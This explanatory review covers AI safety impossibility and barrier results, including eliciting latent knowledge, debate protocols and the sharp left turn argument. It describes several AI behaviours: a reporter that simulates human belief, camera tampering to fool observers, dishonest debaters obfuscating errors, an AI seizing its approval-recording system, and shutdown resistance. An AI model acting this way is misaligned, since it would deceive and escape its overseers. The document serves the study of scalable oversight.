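Yao gives only an informal argument for the claim that making an AI more capable generally makes it less safe. The remaining sound results are elementary. Observing a one-in-a-million disaster takes roughly a million samples, although people also prepare for disasters they have not observed, as pilots do in simulators. And for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but fails on an untested input.

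Yao wrote that a Lean check of the core theorems was in progress, but the errors above suggest that several could not pass as stated. The paper concludes that developers must limit capability, accept risks they cannot rule out, or find new approaches to safety. Those options deserve discussion, but the theorems do not show that developers must choose among them.

### The search for limits of control

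In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sort more than forty results and conjectures by cause. Some, such as Rice's theorem, come from the limits of proof, and others come from the limits of generalizing from finite experience. Others, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about preferences, arise because different explanations fit the same data. The rest involve conflicts between goals or a lack of computing resources.

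The survey records how well established each item is. Several are unproved, including some well-known claims that people will be unable to understand advanced AI, and others are proved only for very strict definitions. Roman Yampolskiy argued that people cannot fully control a superior intelligence, based on self-referential commands similar to "Disobey this order." As the survey points out, his proof applies equally to controlling another person or oneself, so it rules out a kind of control that nobody has over anything complicated.

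Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that complete safety cannot be guaranteed but that probabilistic guarantees are possible. One reason they give for the lack of a complete guarantee is the limits of proof, but these do not prevent proofs about particular programs. Their better reason is that an AI operates in a physical world whose laws and present state people only partly know, so even a flawless proof about its program depends on assumptions that could be false.

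Someone who knew the survey posted the forum question *Searching for Impossibility Results or No-Go Theorems for provable safety* because most of the results seemed too general to guide research. For example, a theorem that no method can verify every mathematical proof reveals little about which restricted systems can be verified. The poster asked for limits on particular approaches, or for impossibility results in small simulated environments that did not just follow from the general theorems. One person replied that researchers had not yet formalized what they needed to prove. A reader of William Gasarch's blog had made the same point about barrier results in mathematics.

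Some people think the field should put far more effort into finding limits, because people can work for a long time on a problem that has no solution. Inventors spent centuries on perpetual motion machines, and David Hilbert's programme to secure the foundations of mathematics ran for decades before Kurt Gödel showed that its goal could not be achieved. Researchers have worked on controlling advanced AI for about two decades, and nobody has proved that the problem has a solution. Nor can they find out by trial and error if one failure could kill everyone. Funders have spent tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that a solution exists, so they argue that spending a few million on the possibility that none does would be a cheap hedge. Brcic and Yampolskiy also think that starting from the limits of AI and working back to current technology is more prudent than reacting to each new system.

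There is a good case for trying to prove that no method can keep the risk from advanced AI below an acceptable level. A proof would give governments a strong reason to forbid the technology, and a failed attempt might still produce better definitions. Choosing the definitions is difficult. Some advocates of this research ask whether one can guarantee that AI, including every later version of it, will never cause lethal side effects anywhere, a standard that the inventors of the aeroplane could not have met either. An impossibility theorem would be more persuasive if it used a standard of safety that people would accept as success.

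### Which methods these results cover

Nobody proposes to make AI safe with a program that judges every possible program correctly. Antivirus software is the closest thing in practice. In the 1980s Fred Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can detect every computer virus without false alarms. People kept using virus scanners because a scanner that catches most viruses is still useful.

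The coNP theorem covers general-purpose programs for verifying neural networks, which researchers do work on. Yao mentions one, Reluplex, which has shown promise on specific, limited problems. Unless P = NP, no such program will be fast for every network, so its designers have to look for the kinds of network and property that it can verify quickly.

Nayebi relates his model to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people compare an AI's answers and the AI learns to produce the kind they prefer. His lower bounds for sampling apply to a particular procedure for exchanging estimates, which developers do not use. But the same reasoning applies to any method that learns only from randomly chosen examples, because such a method will usually miss a sufficiently rare problem.

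The elementary theorem about finite tests applies most directly, since AI companies rely heavily on testing when deciding whether to release a model. Passing a set of tests cannot by itself show that a model is safe on other inputs. Showing this also requires either information about how the model works inside or a reason to think that untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

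## Counterexamples to training AI under a weaker judge

Testing an AI system, or training it on people's ratings, requires someone who can tell good answers from bad ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may be unable to judge whether a superhuman system's behaviour is desirable, or whether its justification for that behaviour is valid. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such systems scalable oversight. In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described existing methods as inadequate for this, even if one ignores the risk that a system deliberately deceives its trainers.

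Researchers have found counterexamples to two proposed remedies. One trains a system to report what it has already worked out for its own purposes, and the other has two systems argue in front of a human judge.

### The vault and the two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show next if the AI takes a given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

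Some actions might produce a video of a safe diamond because somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. To predict that video reliably, the predictor must use information about the trick somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Adding more cameras might help for a while, but a capable enough AI could find plans that fool those too.

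The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly. The *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that.

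| What happens to the diamond | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | No | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where people cannot supply the right label. If people also mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

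This is the same kind of problem as inferring a person's goals from behaviour, because two explanations fit the data. No method that chooses a reporter only by its score on correctly labelled questions is guaranteed to produce the direct translator. Training might still produce it, because training methods favour some networks over others with the same score. Christiano and colleagues thought the simple approach could plausibly work, but they wanted a reason to expect that it would.

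### Proposals and counterexamples

The researchers look for a better method by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation where it could produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible or that the method would work there. If neither argument succeeds, the builder has to propose something new.

In these deliberately simple situations, both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network of facts linked by probabilities. The person's network might have one entry for where the diamond is, while the predictor's has a separate entry for what is at each point in space.

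Under one proposal, a person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the observers, and then uses this inside knowledge to label the video truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer is penalised for giving the wrong answer, so training should favour the direct translator.

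The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a much more careful observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training, because a human operator can only use tricks that a human could understand. But it fails when the AI tampers with the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people what they are missing. The assistants would run experiments, suggest theories and explain the results, and the better-informed operator would label harder cases. Several methods exist for training trustworthy assistants, including debate, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these work perfectly.

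In the counterexample to this proposal, training changes the predictor in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not anybody could explain the change. Finding the same knowledge in a form people can understand might take far more computation. For example, a program that explains why each protein folds as it does could take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the folded shape. If the explanations need more computation than developers can provide, the AI may exploit facts that neither people nor their assistants understand. This counterexample depends on Christiano and colleagues' requirement that a solution need only slightly more computation than training the AI without it, which they impose because they expect developers to have strong incentives to build the system that needs less.

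Other proposals keep the labels and penalize the human simulator for how it works. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so penalizing complexity might favour the translator. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, translating its calculations into statements about people and diamonds could be more complicated than imitating a person.

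Penalizing computing time has a similar problem, but the counterexample is weaker. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a training set that gives the translator a lasting advantage. They were also unsure about a proposal to compare answers across cases. If two videos are almost identical but only one shows obvious tampering, a reporter that reports tampering only in that one looks suspicious. A more sophisticated simulator might give consistent answers, but they called their argument for this "very far from watertight".

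Each of these counterexamples defeats a proposal or a family of similar proposals, and both the counterexamples and the proposals are described informally. The counterexamples are therefore not a barrier result. Christiano and colleagues themselves saw no clear evidence of a fundamental difficulty behind them.

### Why Christiano plans for the worst case

Paul Christiano explains this way of working in *My research methodology*. He rejects a training method once he can tell any plausible story in which it is too expensive to compete or produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. The story can be unlikely, but it can't contradict what he knows about the world.

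For ELK, the breaker must also show that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases do not count. The usual evidence that the model knows is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

Some stories fail the test of plausibility. In one of Christiano's, an AI predicted human behaviour by simulating the world atom by atom. He noticed that a computer cannot do this when it is part of the world it is simulating. He then gave the AI a less detailed model that was still unfamiliar to people, and concluded that the problem remained.

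One objection is that this standard rejects methods that would work in practice. Real neural networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets, and the simple approach to training a reporter might be good enough. One critic thought planning for one speculative danger after another limits researchers to a few contorted methods.

Christiano replies that a method which works on today's systems could fail soon after AI systems outsmart people, leaving little time to find a replacement. A method that works in every plausible case would not depend on guesses about future systems. It may also be quicker to find, because thinking of a failure takes less time than running an experiment. As for unrealistic stories, he expects powerful networks to do some simple reasoning along with much else, and he doubts a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning.

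This is a good reason to look for methods that work in the worst case, but a much weaker reason to expect a rejected method to fail, and Christiano does not claim that it will. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that theory would yield no big insights and only experiments would matter, so he wanted researchers to do both theory and experiments. He and his colleagues also expected some of the simplest approaches to ELK to play a part in any practical attempt. In such an attempt, a counterexample is most useful as a description of what to test for.

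Christiano also hoped to learn from failure. If every method seemed doomed, he would try to combine the separate failure stories into one explanation of why alignment might be impossible. He compared this to P versus NP, where researchers who could not solve the problem at least learned why it is hard. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends treating the game as cooperative, since builder and breaker want the same thing.

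### The ELK prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the ELK report, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem unsolved in the worst case because ARC could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of. It said these failures might or might not occur in practice. In the original report, Christiano had estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

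As of July 2026, researchers had not solved the closely related problem of checking an AI's work when people have no description of the required procedure, as when they train an AI on a task they cannot do themselves. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) develops methods for cases in which people can describe the procedure but lack the resources to carry it out, and leaves cases without a description for future research.

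### Debate and the theorem behind it

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI through debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The three researchers hoped the judge would need to settle only one small point of the dispute.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the calculation step by step. The second disputes a single step, which uses a standard library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that a different version is installed. The judge can settle the debate by checking the version number, without understanding the whole program.

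The 2018 paper supported this idea with a theorem. A judge limited to polynomial time can check "yes" answers to problems in NP when given a single certificate. With two debaters of unlimited computing power, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

The standard example is a claim of the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, there is a w that makes this formula true". The opponent chooses x, the defender chooses y, the opponent chooses z, and the defender chooses w. The judge then puts the four values into the formula. The defender can always make the formula true if the claim is true, and the opponent can always make it false if the claim is false. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations of values, but the judge has to evaluate only one.

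The theorem assumes that the debaters choose perfectly, which could take them exponential time. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and an honest one might know that a claim is false without being able to find the move that exposes it.

### Errors that neither side can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains an error. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither can tell which step is wrong, so the honest debater cannot show the judge a reason to reject the argument.

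For example, a computer can often show that a number is composite without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, it would divide 2⁹¹ − 2, but the division leaves a remainder of 35. The remainder shows that 91 is composite without giving its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, whereas nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The debater divides the smaller whole numbers above 1 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but has to choose which one to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ranges, and the two repeat the process until a single number remains. An honest debater who guesses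 each time has almost no chance of ending at a factor.

In this case, an honest debater allowed to present a separate argument could show the judge the quick test. Harder questions may have no such test, and the honest debater would then have to find the error.

The example is a conditional barrier for debates in which the honest side must locate a false step to win. It assumes that factoring is hard, which has not been proved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also report that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments on debate, which is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

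### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out their whole argument. The paper proves that, in several settings, the honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the task itself. The number of questions for a human judge stays fixed however long the computation is. People checking a legal contract, for example, might read only a few sentences, whatever its length.

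When a debater writes out the whole argument, an honest opponent with similar computing power can repeat the work and point to the first mistake. The dishonest debater in the factoring example could not write out its argument, because a search through all possible factors of a 600-digit number would be impossibly long.

This protocol assumes that a complete argument, with steps simple enough for a person to judge, is short enough for the debaters to produce. This is a severe restriction because, in the programming example, the system would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, including the parts nobody disputes. The original form of debate let the debaters skip those parts. The researchers also extended their results to human judgements that vary at random, and checked the main theorem for that case in Lean.

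### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol lets debaters skip the undisputed parts again, but no longer requires the honest side to find the error. It gives the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover divides the claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each.
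3. The prover chooses a subclaim to examine next and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains if the estimate was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if the estimate was wrong in the other direction.

The prover can also earn rewards before the last round, by predicting how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its previous ones.

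Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover then has to choose a subclaim and say whether 90 per cent is too high or too low. It cannot know, so on average it gains nothing. In the original form of debate, the honest side would have to find the false subclaim.

The main theorem guarantees an honest prover a minimum average reward against any estimator, provided the prover can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. It also guarantees that for every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to an amount proportional to how often its answers are right, plus a small error.

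Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of changing. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least two of those eight are wrong. If exactly two are wrong, chosen at random, each of the eight has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to disappear. This is the worst case, so ρ is 100/25 = 4.

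A mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and every step is equally likely to be the wrong one, each step has only a 1 per cent chance of error but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

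Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, an honest debater in the original protocol who picked subclaims at random would need about 100,000 (10⁵) debates to catch a single hidden error. In the new protocol, an argument with ρ = 4 needs on the order of 1,000 (4⁵) debates to give a useful training signal.

But the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. So the claim that the estimator needs only "comparable" effort holds when q is small and fixed, but stability saves the most when q is much larger than ρ.

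If an honest prover knows only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer kind of error, and their limit on dishonest provers does not require stability. A more serious gap is that the theorem proves a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to train one. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly comparing its probabilities with the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice.

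The definition of stability also had to be corrected, because the one in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The new protocol does not let debaters answer each other's arguments, and the UK AISI, a government research institute, lists how to restore this ability among the open problems.

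### Human judgement as an oracle

Theorems about debate usually treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. A useful theorem must then hold for every possible oracle, so its proof has to relativize. Relativizing proofs cannot settle P versus NP, but for debate a proof that does not relativize is of little use, because it depends on information about human judgement that nobody has.

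According to Chen and colleagues, the UK AISI's alignment team holds that results about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement rules out IP = PSPACE, the best-known result about a single AI convincing a weak judge. Its proof needs a formula that the judge can turn into a polynomial, and nobody has a formula for whether a contract is fair. The theorem about debate does relativize, which is one reason researchers use two competing systems.

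That requirement makes sense when the answer depends on human opinion. If the task is purely formal, such as checking a calculation, the other techniques remain available. A result can relativize and still not be useful. For example, an oracle for human judgement leaves out the AI systems' own unexplained hunches, which some researchers propose to model with a second oracle.

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient relativizing method lets a single AI convince a weak judge about every computation. For example, an answer might depend on whether the number of "yes" replies to 1,000 human judgements is odd. If the AI misreports one reply, the answer reverses, but a judge who checks ten replies at random has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the false one. In a debate, an opponent that knew the replies could point to it.

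Chen and colleagues avoid this result by covering only robust computations, meaning those whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the replies are wrong. In one of their protocols, the AI first commits to all the replies with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it cannot change them later. It then uses standard cryptographic methods to prove that those replies lead to its conclusion, and the judge checks a random sample of the replies.

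If the conclusion still holds when 1 per cent of the replies are wrong, a dishonest AI has to falsify more than 1 per cent of them to change it. A sample of 200 replies would miss every false one less than 14 per cent of the time, whether there are 10,000 replies or a million. Repeating the check reduces the risk further. This protocol is secure only against an AI with limited computing power, although other protocols in the paper do not need that assumption.

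Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could reverse means little. One could make some tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. The robustness assumption, like the stability assumption in prover–estimator debate, excludes arguments in which every step is essential.

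Their other protocol needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the judge can evaluate at any point. Such an oracle resembles the strengthened one that Aaronson and Wigderson used to study algebrization. It could represent a database, since one can extend the entries to a low-degree polynomial. It seems a poor model of people, who can answer yes-or-no questions but can't give the polynomial's values at points between yes and no.

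### Experiments

Experiments lag behind the theorems. Apart from the early experiments that produced obfuscated arguments, the debate experiments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite in the July 2026 version of their paper date from 2023 and 2024. Most of the later experiments used language models as both debaters and judges, and there was some evidence that debate made the judges more accurate on standard question sets. Researchers could measure this because they already knew the answers. Applying the results to questions that nobody can check requires assuming that dishonest arguments are no harder to expose there, and the obfuscated arguments problem puts that assumption in doubt.

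Both 2026 papers leave tests of their own protocols to future work. Chen and colleagues want to know which realistic tasks are robust and whether their protocols can run efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that experimenters could measure the prover's average reward. If training reaches the equilibrium that their theorem describes, this average should indicate whether the prover has learned to answer correctly, because a prover without stable arguments that it can defend will receive less than a known threshold.

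## Informal arguments that alignment research misses the hard part

The counterexamples to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge apply to particular methods. Some researchers make the much broader claim that most alignment research avoids the main difficulty. If they are right, many plans will fail for the same reason, like the methods covered by a barrier result. But their arguments are informal and depend on disputed predictions about how AI will develop.

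### Soares's sharp left turn

In a 2022 forum post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reviewed more than a dozen plans for making AI safe. He thought most of them missed the hard part.

He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point start to generalize to situations very different from its training, a change he calls the "sharp left turn". He does not expect the AI's alignment to generalize as well, so an AI that did what its designers wanted during training may pursue something else afterwards.

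Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants. Later, people accumulated knowledge in culture and textbooks much faster than their genes could change, and used some of it to invent birth control. They became far more capable without becoming similarly more committed to having descendants. Soares expects an AI to gain many of its abilities in a similar way, outside the training that shapes its goals.

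Suppose developers want an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This is a simple goal, since diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a certain pattern. Developers could reward the AI for making diamond-like objects in many training environments. Soares thinks people have basically no idea how to make sure the AI would still aim for diamond after the turn.

Another researcher, Vivek Hebbar, had objected in conversation that every correction during training teaches an AI something about both how to achieve things and what to achieve. Developers with a perfect measure of success could therefore keep training until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares replied that this assumes all of the AI's abilities come from training. Much of his argument depends on some abilities coming from elsewhere, but his only evidence for this is the analogy with human culture.

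### Truthful AI, latent knowledge and concept extrapolation

Soares presented most of the plans as imaginary conversations with their supporters. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them, and he showed only a few of the conversations to the people concerned.

One plan, which Soares associates with Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to train AI systems to be truthful so that people could ask an AI whether it was plotting against them. Soares answers that truth is a harder target than diamond, because defining it involves what the AI's listeners believe, which facts the AI may leave out, and when its way of explaining an unfamiliar concept counts as manipulation. He argues that anyone who could keep an AI truthful after the turn would already have solved the hard part.

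Cotton-Barratt replied under the post that his work on truthfulness was not an attempt to solve the hard part. He hoped that truthful AI would make society better able to deal with difficult problems, and that the topic would attract talented people who were not yet thinking about alignment. He could not yet see the hard part clearly, and he feared that a direct attempt would turn out to miss the point. He also wanted to know what exactly would count as a sharp left turn and whether there would be one. He thus answered the charge that he misunderstood the problem, but he also confirmed that the plan leaves the hard part for later.

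A second plan is to elicit latent knowledge, using a reporter to reveal the first signs that the AI is considering deception so that developers can train the deception away. Soares argues that if the AI's new abilities do not come from training, further training may not correct it easily or quickly, and that its concepts might suddenly become unreadable. He compares the reporter to a brain scanner that researchers refine by testing it on animals throughout evolution. The scanner might show what an ape sees but fail once the ape's descendants start thinking about abstract mathematics. A reporter that could keep up with the AI would need great abilities of its own, and people would then have to keep the reporter truthful.

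The third plan, concept extrapolation, comes from Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem about inferring preferences, and his colleague Rebecca Gorman. They want an AI's goal to change along with its understanding of the world. Their test uses images of faces with words written on them. In the labelled images, the expression and the word always agree. In other images they conflict, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD" on it. The program should notice that either feature could explain the labels, and ask a person which one matters.

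The post includes replies from Armstrong and Gorman. Gorman accepted that an AI will acquire abilities more easily than an understanding of human values, and she saw this as a reason to work on values now, hoping that some methods would carry over from simple systems to advanced ones. Armstrong argued that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least temporarily, and that the next insights would come from experiments. Soares thought that asking about ambiguous cases was a worthwhile precaution, but that it only refines the instructions to an AI that developers can already direct. He wanted to know how they would direct one after the turn.

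In his final count, Soares finds that about three approaches supported by MIRI, his own organization, address part of the hard problem, and one or two others might. Two more could add a little safety, and at least nine assume the problem away or try to avoid it. He acknowledges that MIRI supports most of the work he rates favourably, and explains that it funds, or offers to fund, most of the researchers he considers to be working on the problem.

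### The missing parts of a barrier argument

Soares wrote that he was summarizing his views and not giving full arguments for them. Putting his case into the form of a barrier argument shows how much would still have to be added:

| Part | What the post supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Keep an AI directed at a chosen goal after its abilities generalize | A precise test of when this has happened |
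| Method class | Examples of plans that he thinks will fail | A rule for deciding whether a new plan belongs |
| Shared property | The plans assume that alignment keeps up with ability, or try to do without an AI that has made the turn | Proof that each plan depends on this |
| Countermodel | An AI that behaves well in training and then changes, with human evolution as an analogy | A worked-out case in which everything a plan relies on holds but alignment fails |
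| Assumption | Large gains in ability come from outside training | Evidence that they will |

A countermodel is easy to give for one narrow class of methods, those that look only at an AI's behaviour in training. Suppose one AI in the diamond project wants diamonds and another wants its trainers' approval, which it can get during training only by making diamonds. The two behave identically in training, so any such method must accept both or reject both. Later, the second AI may find an easier way to get approval, such as taking control of the system that records it.

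This example shows that good behaviour in training cannot guarantee alignment, even if abilities grow slowly. It does not show that training is likely to produce the second AI, and Soares needs that claim to conclude the plans will fail. It also does not cover the plan to elicit latent knowledge, because the reporter also reads the AI's internal calculations. For that plan he needs a separate scenario, in which the calculations become unreadable. His argument therefore resembles the builder–breaker game, with a new counterexample for each proposal, more than a single barrier.

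### Comparisons with P versus NP

In *Call for suggestions* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak asked forum readers what to include in a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard, which he taught that autumn, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*. One reader suggested a unit on "obstructions/barriers" in the sense of the natural proofs barrier, while warning that they would be much less crisp than in mathematics. The reader gave two examples:

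- People will get only one attempt at making a fully superhuman AI safe, so a method that requires them to observe such an AI first will not work.
- An AI that is smarter than people will think in ways that are alien to them, so a method that requires it to think only in ways they already understand will not work.

The first example has a clear method class, since one can usually tell whether a plan involves observing a fully superhuman AI. It assumes that the first failure would be fatal. The second example's premise is weaker, because an AI could outperform people by being faster and cheaper while still reasoning in steps they recognize.

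Another reader agreed that the field should emphasize such barriers, but drew a different lesson from P versus NP. Proofs rule out many direct approaches to that question, so complexity theorists who want to answer it usually study related problems that they would have to solve first or at the same time. They find it slightly embarrassing to say they are working on P versus NP itself. The reader thought alignment was similar, because many people had tried to solve the whole problem, found that they could not write down a solution, and turned to smaller questions that might give some progress on the hard part.

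Complexity theorists and alignment researchers may behave alike, but for different reasons. Complexity theorists are responding to barrier results, which they can also use to check new ideas. The alignment researchers in this account changed direction because they had run out of ideas, and they have no similar way to check whether a smaller question bears on the hard part. Indirect work can still succeed, as when algebraic complexity, one of the reader's examples, led to the claimed proofs about the permanent in November 2026. Someone who replied to the comparison thought alignment would probably be easier than P versus NP, but complained that there was still no good explanation of what its hard part is.

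In the same discussion, Barak remarked that the question of how a weak agent can check a strong one is close to his own research on interactive proofs. A reader asked, without offering a proof, whether explaining how agents should reason with limited computing power is at least as hard as much of complexity theory. If so, researchers could hardly expect to finish before advanced AI arrives.

Alignment researchers had already discussed whether any such proofs exist for their field. One had defended working on flawed ideas, arguing that people can correct them and keep the useful parts. A colleague objected that this assumes the problem has a solution, and cited theorems such as the proof that no general formula using roots solves fifth-degree equations. A third person answered that nobody had proved that the existing approaches to alignment must fail, whereas theorists have proved limits on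 techniques for P versus NP. The colleague then suggested looking for a contradiction in the idea of alignment itself, which would be an impossibility theorem rather than a barrier result.

### Why the usual tests are hard to apply

In most fields, researchers without a proof can settle a disagreement by experiment. Scientists compare a model's predictions with what happens, and engineers try a design, see how it fails and fix it. The Saturn V rocket's engines shook and its metal sheets warped, but Apollo engineers made it safe enough to carry people by testing it repeatedly.

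Alignment researchers cannot yet do this with an AI far more capable than people, and they might not get a second attempt if they fail. They are like doctors trying to cure a disease that has not yet appeared. They can experiment on current systems, but they also need a reason to believe that future ones will be similar. This problem was more severe a few years ago than it is in 2026, when researchers can directly study AI systems that produce major mathematical proofs.

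Soares wrote that his view does not predict much more evidence before the turn. Good behaviour by current systems therefore does not count strongly against his view, but this also makes the view hard to test.

One response is to borrow methods from theoretical computer science. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, for instance, holds that an AI's intelligence does not determine its goals. Some people argue that a very intelligent AI would understand what its designers really wanted and would therefore do it. A countermodel is an equally intelligent AI that understands this just as well but cares only about making paperclips, so no argument that relies on intelligence alone can show that an AI will be aligned.

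This comes closer to a barrier argument than Soares's case does, because the class of arguments is clear. It also gives a quick check on new arguments, as the barriers for P versus NP do. Minor exceptions, such as goals too complicated for a simple mind to hold, do not affect it. But it covers few actual plans, because developers train an AI to behave in certain ways as well as making it intelligent.

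Bostrom also claimed that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on, and Alex Turner and colleagues turned this claim into a theorem. Suppose an AI can either shut down or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes. Of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes, shutting down gets the highest reward in 6, and staying on is better in the other 18. The theorem generalizes this result to environments with suitable symmetries.

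The theorem is about AIs that choose the best possible actions for their goals. It counts goals but does not show which ones training will produce. Developers do not pick goals at random, so 18 in 24 is not the probability that a trained AI would resist being switched off.

### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. Yudkowsky writes that people are not on course to solve the listed problems in time, and that he is making no strong claim about what is impossible in principle.

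Paul Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers choose whatever is most tractable. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same complaint but takes it as given. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* adds that most research on directing AI probably also makes AI more capable. Even if all these claims are true, they describe what researchers work on and the order in which discoveries may come, and do not show that any method must fail.

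Christiano's main objection to the pessimists is that refuting one version of a research programme doesn't show that the programme can't succeed, because only one version has to work and future researchers will get to choose it. A critic therefore has to address the strongest versions and ask whether the objections would still hold as people learn more. There are also several separate programmes, and only one has to succeed.

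The strength of this last point depends on whether the programmes would fail for the same reason. Suppose there are ten, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds about 40 per cent of the time. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 5 per cent. Soares accepts this reasoning, and wrote that a hundred largely unrelated programmes aimed at the hard part would give him hope even if he expected each one to fail. But he thinks most existing programmes share a flaw. A barrier result could prove that they do, and would also cover versions nobody has invented yet.

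Christiano also doubts that there will be a sharp turn. Developers can keep training an AI while its intelligence gradually increases, so its alignment never has to hold through one enormous change. He considers animal breeding a better analogy than natural selection, because developers choose what to reward. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the whole present range of human behaviour, and that the method might break down only far beyond that range. He expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments before the first attempt that has to succeed.

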